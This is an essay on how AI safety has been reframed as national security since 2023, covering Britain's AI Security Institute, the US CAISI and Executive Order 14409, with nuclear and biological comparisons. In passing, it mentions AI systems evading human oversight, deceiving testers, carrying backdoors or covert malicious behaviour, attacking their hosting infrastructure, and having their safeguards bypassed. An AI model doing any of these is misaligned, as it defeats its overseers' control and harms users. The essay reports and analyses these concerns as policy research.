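# AI safety as a national-security matter since 2023, compared with nuclear and biological precedents

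## The claim, its premises and its terms

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accidents, or unwanted behavior by the systems themselves. Britain and the United States began setting up government institutes for this work in late 2023. Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same that June. Both institutes have also taken on security work. Some observers see a repeat of what happened with nuclear danger, which scientists described first and security institutions later took over. Biology may be a second precedent, because research on dangerous microbes came under security rules after the anthrax letters of 2001.

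If AI safety is following the nuclear and biological precedents, the change in who owns the risk will alter which AI dangers researchers study, and those precedents should give some idea how. Owning a risk means having the recognised authority to say what the danger is, which questions about it matter and who counts as an expert. A research agenda is the set of questions that an institution funds, staffs and publishes on, which can differ a good deal from the questions it calls important.

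### Safety and security

An engine failure caused by a cracked fan blade is a safety problem, while a man carrying a bomb into the departures hall is a security problem. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) draws roughly this distinction, with aviation on one side and airport security on the other. The two problems call for different work because a bomber, unlike a fan blade, can study the screening procedure and plan around it.

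Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) make the same point in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice if noise has altered the text. A checksum does not protect against a forger, who can compute a new one for the altered text, so the sender then needs a secret key. The paper therefore sorts AI dangers by intent, with unintended harm under safety and deliberate attack under security.

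Safety and security can also be distinguished by the direction of harm. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes this rule from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety concerns whether the system harms its surroundings, and security concerns whether something in the surroundings harms the system. This rule and the rule about intent mostly agree for aircraft, but they conflict in an important AI case, when a person uses a model to plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen. The rule about intent puts this case under security because the harm is deliberate, while the rule about direction puts it under safety because the harm flows outward from the system. This kind of harm is called misuse risk, and it can correctly be classed as either safety or security.

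Loss-of-control risk, meaning harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, looks like the clearer case. It needs no human adversary, so it ought to be a safety matter under both rules. But people who work under the security label have begun to claim it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. Threat modelling for cases in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it came fifth among the most cost-effective projects. Some of the authors work for companies that sell this sort of testing and monitoring, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand their market. Still, the ranking shows that security specialists can treat the AI system itself as the attacker and keep using familiar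 methods.

Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that this often makes it unclear which risks a Chinese speaker has in mind. Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, thinks the problem goes beyond translation. He imagines engineers who have argued that a self-driving car handles every hazard on their list. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on a software update and changes how the car perceives the road. Reviewers with only one word may ask whether the hazard list is complete without thinking to ask about attackers. He wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate term, *ānbǎo*, for security. His opening example is the British institute's change of name, which would almost disappear in Chinese because engineers translate "AI safety" and "AI security" the same way.

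Governments can also use the same word for different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words occur within 15-word stretches around "safety" more often than chance would predict in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European Union's texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *ānquán* was "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use one vocabulary to govern different things. Word distances in a corpus they assembled themselves are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the pattern fits what each government has regulated: products in the EU, system performance in the United States and public content in China.

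According to Lin and colleagues, the term "AI safety" took hold in the mid-2000s among people worried about hypothetical future systems far beyond human ability, and "safety" meant protecting humanity from those systems. Some researchers later broadened the term to cover nearly any harm from AI. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use. Under the broad definition, an institute that studied only cyberattacks and weapons would still be doing AI safety, so the label wouldn't show that it had dropped loss of control. The Center for AI Policy compared focusing only on misuse to ignoring the state of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

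### How an issue becomes a security matter

A security framing describes a danger chiefly as a threat to a state from adversaries, criminals or rival powers. In international relations, the standard theory of what such descriptions do comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Their approach is called the Copenhagen School, after the city's peace research institute. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) is a short guide to it.

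The process, securitization, has four parts:

- A *securitizing actor*, usually somebody with standing such as a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting.
- That thing is the *referent object*. Most often it is the state, though it can be an economy, a religious community or the climate.
- An *audience*, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts the declaration or rejects it.
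- If the audience accepts, the actor may take *exceptional measures*, steps that the normal rules of politics and law would not allow.

A declaration is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it, and it can fail. The theorists call it a speech act because saying the words performs an act, as saying "I do" does at a wedding. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments handle road safety through ordinary policy, while since September 2001 they have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. The number of deaths didn't decide which danger got which treatment. Under the theory, a securitized danger can still be real, but somebody had to present it as a matter of survival and find listeners who agreed.

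Wæver's earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), links this theory to the ownership of a risk. He argued that describing a problem in security terms means picturing a threat and a defence, and gives the state a large part in dealing with it. He doubted that this always helps. He wrote that those who hold power can securitize an issue "to gain control over it". Wæver had states and their elites in mind, and his argument would also apply to a government that moves an AI institute closer to its intelligence services.

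Still, the theory covers only part of what a transfer of ownership might involve. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that it focuses too narrowly on what dominant actors say, the moment when they say it, and the naming of threats. His objection applies to AI because ministers can rename an institute, change who appoints its director and shift its budget by ordinary administrative decision, without declaring an emergency. Ownership can therefore move without securitization in the strict sense. The reverse can also happen, when an alarming speech leaves every institution unchanged.

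### Threat language and risk language

Officials mean different things when they link AI to security. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish two kinds of language. Officials using threat-based language name an adversary, call for urgent action and justify exceptional measures. Those using risk-based language describe conditions that could lead to harm, usually without naming an enemy, and recommend precaution, monitoring and regulation. Both differ from normal politics, in which people weigh an issue against other goods.

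The study examines 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. It uses a set of 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", to mark passages, counts how often each code appears and notes which ones appear together. The sharpest contrast was between President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress.

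| Share of all coded passages | Executive order, 2023 | Commission report, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's mandate shapes its language, with defence and security bodies tending to talk of threats and civilian departments of risks to manage.

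That is plausible, and it would help the comparison with nuclear history, because it suggests that people describe a subject differently when it moves from one kind of institution to another. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The two documents in the table differ in year and president as well as in the type of body behind them, and the authors say the administration in office may explain the difference, though they call the evidence for this inconclusive. They also chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI alongside national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so the counts can't show how common such talk is in government generally. Their texts end in 2024, before either institute changed its name, so they can serve as a baseline for the period before the shift, if there was one.

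Theorists use the term macrosecuritization for presenting something as a threat to all of humanity. The strongest language of this kind in the collection came from scientists. The extinction statement of May 2023 has been classed as macrosecuritization because it named a danger to survival and asked for a response beyond ordinary risk management.

### Who described the danger in 2023

The statement was a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit, released it on May 30, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signatories that day, describing them as technologists and computer science experts. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind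 and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

The Center for AI Safety tagged about three in five of the first fifty signatories of its *Statement on AI Risk* as AI scientists. Most of the others came from companies, universities and public life. A few had a background in security, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons. Their presence matters a little because it means security experts were involved from the start, though in a project that others led.

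The organisers made the nuclear comparison themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and cited his later call for international coordination to avoid nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. He also described cooperation over nuclear war as a success to copy. The scientists' side therefore first brought nuclear history into this debate as encouragement, although it is now cited as a warning about security institutions.

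Governments followed in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) concerned frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. It said that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and did not clearly rank one above the other. It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, but it called for international cooperation and a shared scientific understanding, and it named no adversary.

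The guest list fits the view that scientists and companies led the field. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations as confirmed attendees. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). On the second day, a smaller group of political leaders discussed safety testing with the ten AI companies named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ministers told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, and that Britain had launched its AI Safety Institute.

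Two problems complicate the claim. The Bletchley attendee list gives countries but not the ministries or agencies that sent people, so we can't count the delegates who did security work, and the companies included Palantir and Helsing, which both supply armed forces. More seriously, security bodies had been writing about AI for years. The commission report with 696 mentions of China came out four years before Bletchley. These bodies had mostly described a contest between states over a useful technology, whereas the scientists of 2023 described a technology that might itself escape control. It is therefore fair to claim that security institutions are taking over the scientists' subject, but not that they had shown no interest in AI before.

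### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Ownership of AI risk is moving from scientists and companies to security institutions.
2. Ownership of nuclear danger, and later of biological danger, moved to security institutions too.
3. In those fields the move changed what researchers studied.
4. AI is similar enough to those fields for the same to follow.

The argument needs all of its premises, and each can fail separately. If security institutions are not taking over AI safety, the nuclear and biological cases might still serve as a warning, but they would not describe what is happening now. If AI differs too much from nuclear and biological technology, the history is still accurate but is no guide to AI.

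The causal claim, that the new owners changed the research, is probably the hardest to establish, because research agendas change for many reasons. A weapons physicist in 1955 had different problems to solve from one in 1945, no matter who paid the salary, because the weapons had changed. Similarly, if AI models become much better at breaking into computers, even an institute run entirely by academics would study hacking more. Attributing a change in research to security ownership therefore requires some reason to think that the questions would have been different under other owners.

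"Changed" must also include improvement. Security institutions may bring steady money, classified intelligence on adversaries, and enough authority to get companies to grant access. A field that gained these things but lost some of its openness would be better in some ways and worse in another, and the word "takeover" tends to obscure the gains.

### Five signs of a shift

Whether ownership has really moved is something one can check. Five signs are worth looking at for each institution.

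- *Name and remit.* What the body calls itself, and which harms its official papers list. A government can alter these in an afternoon.
- *Decision authority.* Who appoints the director, sets priorities, and can stop a project or hold back a product.
- *Money.* How much there is, which department it comes from and what it is for.
- *Access to results.* Who may read the findings, and whether outside researchers can check them.
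- *Topics studied.* What the staff actually work on. This is the nearest thing to a direct measure of the research agenda.

An office's name alone proves little, as an invented example shows. Two countries each have an AI Safety Office with 100 staff, 40 working on loss of control and 60 on misuse. Both offices answer to a science ministry and publish all their work. One government then changes only its office's name, while the other keeps the name and reorganises the office.

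| Sign | The office with a new name | The office that kept its name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and remit | AI Security Office, same list of harms | AI Safety Office, same list of harms |
| Decision authority | Science ministry | Interior ministry |
| Money | Pays for 100 staff, from the science budget | Pays for 200 staff, half from the intelligence budget |
| Access to results | All reports public | Half of the reports secret |
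| Topics studied | 40 people on loss of control, 60 on misuse | 50 people on loss of control, 150 on misuse |

Judging by names would place the shift towards national security in the wrong country. The Center for AI Policy said of the British case that a name change "can be just that", although it thought this one reflected something real.

In the office that kept its name, the share of staff working on loss of control has fallen from 40% to 25%, but their number has risen from 40 to 50. A critic could cite the first change to argue that security ownership has pushed the subject aside, and a defender could cite the second to argue that the subject has never had so much support. An outsider, who can read only half of the reports, might be unable to work out either figure.

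## Britain: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved it within government in July 2026. The new name suggests a move towards national security. The reorganisation brought the institute closer to the prime minister but did not place it under a defence or intelligence agency. Such agencies now work closely with the institute, but none of the main announcements up to December 2026 gives them authority over its staff, budget or choice of tests.

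### The remit of November 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. Its task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was "testing the safety of emerging types of AI". Its first staff came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team ministers had announced in April. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, became chair of the institute.

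*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set out the full plan for the institute, whose mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Staff would test how much a model could help an attacker, how it might affect society, how well its safeguards held, and whether it might escape human control. They would also do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

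National security was part of this plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope", that only governments could run tests requiring very sensitive knowledge, and that the institute would draw on experts from defence and national security. But it used "AI security" only for protecting AI models from people who want to disrupt, damage or steal them. Harm that people do with a model, on purpose or by accident, came under "AI safety". Checking whether a chatbot could help somebody make a nerve agent was therefore safety work in 2023, though by 2025 ministers were calling it security work.

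The institute had little formal power. It was not a regulator, took no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not declare any system safe. Leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their models, but the department said only that it would seek the same access for the institute.

### What Kyle added and disclaimed

Peter Kyle became technology secretary after Labour won the general election of July 2024. On 14 February 2025 he announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, and said it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Ten days later he made the case for the name again in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons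 Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. In the letter, Kyle (2025) also listed the institute's security partners. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, helps assess what advanced models can do in sciences with military uses. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, contributes knowledge of cyberattacks. Kyle also named the Laboratory for AI Security Research. In Munich he had said the work with Dstl would happen, but in the letter he described it as already under way, so it's hard to tell how much of it was new.

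Kyle also told the institute to test models from every country, whether or not their developers release them openly. Earlier in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of sudden progress. He said the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies. The founding plan had promised to make the institute's work available to the world, except for findings that would be unsafe to share.

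These arrangements have the institute cooperate with security bodies without putting it under their control. The criminal misuse team is part of the institute, and the minister for science gave the instruction to test foreign models. Neither the letter nor the speech gives the Home Office, Dstl or the NCSC the power to set priorities or stop a project. The secrecy about test results comes closest to security control, but Kyle did not say who would decide what to withhold.

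He was firmer about what the institute would not cover. In Munich he said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said more loosely that their work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. He told Onwurah that other programmes in his department dealt with them, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination.

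| Area of testing planned in 2023 | What Kyle said in February 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Help for attackers: cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation, weapons | Put chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks first; added fraud and child sexual abuse |
| Effects on society: psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, damage to democracy | Disclaimed bias and sent it to other programmes |
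| Safeguards and the security of the system | Reported that people could get round the safeguards of every model tested |
| Loss of control | Kept it, mostly as a danger of the future |

### A narrowing, or a better label?

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the announcement a pivot. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, thought the partnership with Dstl was the important part. Khlaaf (2025) took it as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using advanced AI in defence and national security. She thought such use dangerous because hackers can exploit weaknesses in these models and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them.

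In her statement, she welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these dangers, and she did not complain about the loss of work on bias. But she feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would lead to military systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence.

The government said that little had changed. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Yet the same release called the institute "revitalised" and the day's announcement a "reset". Officials seem to have wanted credit for a new direction while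 denying that the direction had changed.

The founding plan supports the government's account on most subjects. In 2023 it already covered weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards and loss of control, and it promised to use defence expertise. Kyle kept loss of control as a concern, telling his Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and citing Yoshua Bengio's warning that risks might come from the models themselves. Hogarth's claim is mostly true, but only under the broader, 2025 meaning of "security".

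The plan contradicts the government on bias. One of its four areas included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and a method of finding bias in training data was among the first examples of what the institute might build. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts, which suggests that it had not always left these subjects alone. Freedom of speech was not one of the planned areas, although the department wanted to study disinformation and the "filter bubbles" that personalised assistants may create.

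But the department wrote only that early tests would "likely" cover the four areas, and a small team may have spent little time on bias in practice. If so, the renaming changed the remit to match the work the team was already doing, much as Kyle said. Even then, the new remit meant that staff shouldn't return to bias.

The documents don't fully support Khlaaf's prediction about defence. Kyle assigned Dstl to help find out what models can do, which is different from approving them for the armed forces. Khlaaf has a better case on industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement to explore uses of AI in public services with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI evaluates. Another unit negotiated it, but the same government was now both testing the company's products and looking for ways to use them. However, the institute depended on companies before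 the renaming, since the 2023 plan already relied on their pledges.

The institute dropped bias from its remit and added fraud and child abuse. Its focus did shift towards security, but less than the change of name suggests.

### Money and staff

The Taskforce began with £100 million, which the government described as more than any other country was spending on AI safety. Ministers promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. They planned to pay for this from the research and development budget.

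Support has grown since the renaming. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package for AI firms, public services and protection against threats. Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) reported £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. Such totals are a poor guide to annual spending because a government can spread them over any number of years. Staff numbers are easier to interpret. The institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. By October 2026 it had over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

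On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported £500 million of new money in the Budget for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Most of those purposes have little to do with AISI, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as funding for AI safety research.

Nothing in these announcements suggests that the institute is funded from a defence or intelligence budget. The Treasury presented the October funding as part of a plan for AI, alongside support for British companies. The security label may have made funding easier to win, but warnings about AI had also become much more prominent by then, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

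### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology the same month. He moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. He also set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, separate from the 2023 Taskforce.

This took the institute out of a science ministry, the largest change in decision authority since 2023, but did not transfer it to the security services. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives growth, prosperity and faster adoption of AI in public services as the reasons for bringing AI policy to the centre. The same reorganisation moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for threats to national security, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. If the prime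 minister had wanted to gather security work around him, he would probably have left the unit where it was.

The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as helping governments gain a scientific understanding of the dangers of advanced AI. Security appears in the statement only as part of the institute's name.

In September, Jade Leung became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave AISI direct access to Downing Street. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both full-time roles because of personal circumstances. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Leung had helped to build the institute's research programme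 before she became a security adviser, so the institute's researchers may have influenced the government's approach to security, rather than security agencies taking control of the researchers.

### The October measures and the November letter

On 12 October 2026 the government announced a set of defences against AI risks. Ministers decided to extend two pilot projects that had used advanced models to help find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems. They would also consider new rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime around it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also describes joint work by AISI and the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

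The joint work is another case of cooperation, since neither body received power over the other. The bill is more relevant to the question of ownership. Ministers said that changes to it could help protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. Such changes would bring loss of control, which scientists had presented as a danger to humanity, into a cyber security law. As of October, the government was only exploring the idea.

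Seven weeks later, on 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about this danger (De Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair Commons committees (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

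The letter also gave figures on hacking. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete on its own. This length had been doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*), but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

Burnham repeated the directors' warning almost word for word, telling MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI will publish proposals for the standards behind the agreement. If owning a risk means having the authority to say what the danger is, AISI's scientists and officials owned much of the AI risk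 in November 2026, regardless of the institute's name.

Burnham spoke a few days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI tools had made possible, although investigators had not finished their work. He also cited the NCSC, which had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack gave his warning urgency it might otherwise have lacked. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the speech was at most a securitizing move, because Burnham described a "dangerous tipping point" but responded through ordinary politics, with a committee, a bill and diplomacy.

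### Access without legal power

AISI still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". But the main provisions of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead tighten the rules for essential services, extend the law to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be open and offered them independent tests by AISI.

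At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the companies had told him that governments needed to act. One of his proposed principles for the G20 is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.

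AISI relies on the goodwill of AI companies for access to new models, and it lost that access once in 2026. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who draw on Politico and the *Telegraph*. The British government has not described the episode in these terms, but its announcement of 12 October is consistent with this account. It said that AISI was now testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

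This is the clearest case so far of a government's security review determining what AISI could study and when. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access and give more support to private testing firms and international research. Changing the institute's name or department would not have prevented the interruption, because the companies are American and the request came from Washington.

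## The United States: from a safety institute to classified testing

The American government renamed its AI Safety Institute four months after the British renamed theirs. In June 2026 President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications, the job of deciding which AI models are dangerous enough to need a special review. According to press reports a week later, officials had also told the institute to stop publishing its test results. Both decision authority and access to results have therefore moved in the United States, while in Britain most authority over testing stayed where it was. But security agencies had a part in American AI testing well before 2025, and the Commerce Department and the White House made some of the biggest decisions of 2026, so intelligence agencies have not simply taken over from scientists.

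### Before the renaming

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act, a law dating from the Korean War, to make companies report on their most powerful models and share the results of their safety tests. His concerns included models that might help with weapons and cyberattacks or evade human control by deceiving people. He also told the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to develop its own tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

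The Commerce Department put the new institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency best known for its work on measurement. The institute's first assignment was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could study new risks and known harms.

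Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 then divided the testing among agencies. The institute would be the companies' main contact in government and would lead unclassified tests of new models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", a model's ability to act on its own. The NSA would run classified tests of models' cyberattack capabilities. The Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks, mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

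The NNSA had already been testing since April 2024 whether Anthropic's Claude models would give away information useful for building a nuclear bomb. Only a weapons agency can do this well, because the law keeps many of the right answers secret and a civilian tester could not tell whether the model's answers were correct. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed through the partnership, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. It sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests. The classifier is a clear gain from working with a security agency, although outsiders cannot check the secret part of the work.

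In November 2024 the institute brought the agencies together in a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. When Biden left office, security agencies were already doing secret tests of AI models, but the institute, a civilian body, dealt with the companies and chaired the taskforce.

### "Demonstrable risks"

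Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 3 June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), its tasks included leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

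Much of this repeated Biden's memorandum, which had already made the institute the companies' main contact and assigned it those three subjects to test. But the new list omitted system autonomy, which the memorandum had included.

The word "demonstrable" could also matter. Testers can already demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but nobody can demonstrate that a model not yet built would escape its developers' control. An official who read the word strictly could dismiss most research on loss of control as speculation. The statement also supports a broader reading. An official could argue that "such as" leaves the list open and that experiments can demonstrate early forms of the problem, for example a model that deceives its testers.

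Most of the new tasks Lutnick gave CAISI concerned foreign rivals. It would assess "adversary AI systems", follow the international competition in AI, and check models from adversary countries for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", which includes AI secretly working against its users. CAISI would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is trade policy and has little to do with safety or security.

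Lutnick's statement is hard to fit into the Copenhagen School's theory, in which talk of a threat justifies exceptional measures. He tied the institute to national security while promising companies fewer limits, and he complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations."

### More models to test

The renamed institute, CAISI, kept testing models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and had since renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. By the time of the announcement it had completed more than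 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying system can do. Experts from other agencies may join the tests, and they give regular feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

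The institute therefore got better access under its security remit than it had as a safety institute, though the remit may not be the only reason. Axios noted reports from the day before that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. A company that expects compulsory checks has good reason to volunteer. The models had also become more worrying.

Chris Fall had only just become director of CAISI when the agreements came out. His predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

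### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, partly because of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most of the order is about defending computers. Agencies must strengthen their networks, the Treasury must organise a clearinghouse where companies and operators of vital services share newly found flaws, and prosecutors must prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into systems. The word "safety" does not appear in the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

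The third section sets up the review of new models. It divides the work like this:

| Step | Who is in charge | Who must be consulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, Commerce Department through NIST |
| Decide the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others from the Department of War |
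| Design a voluntary framework for access | Treasury, NSA, CISA | The same officials as for the benchmark |

The benchmark tests what a model can do in cyberattacks. A model that scores above the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The order requires NIST's advice on the benchmark but not on the threshold, and it does not mention CAISI. Lutnick had put CAISI at the centre of government testing a year earlier, but the head of an intelligence agency now made the most consequential judgement about a new model.

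A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might include banks, hospitals and utilities, which could use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before criminals get hold of it. The public may have to wait longer than these partners for access.

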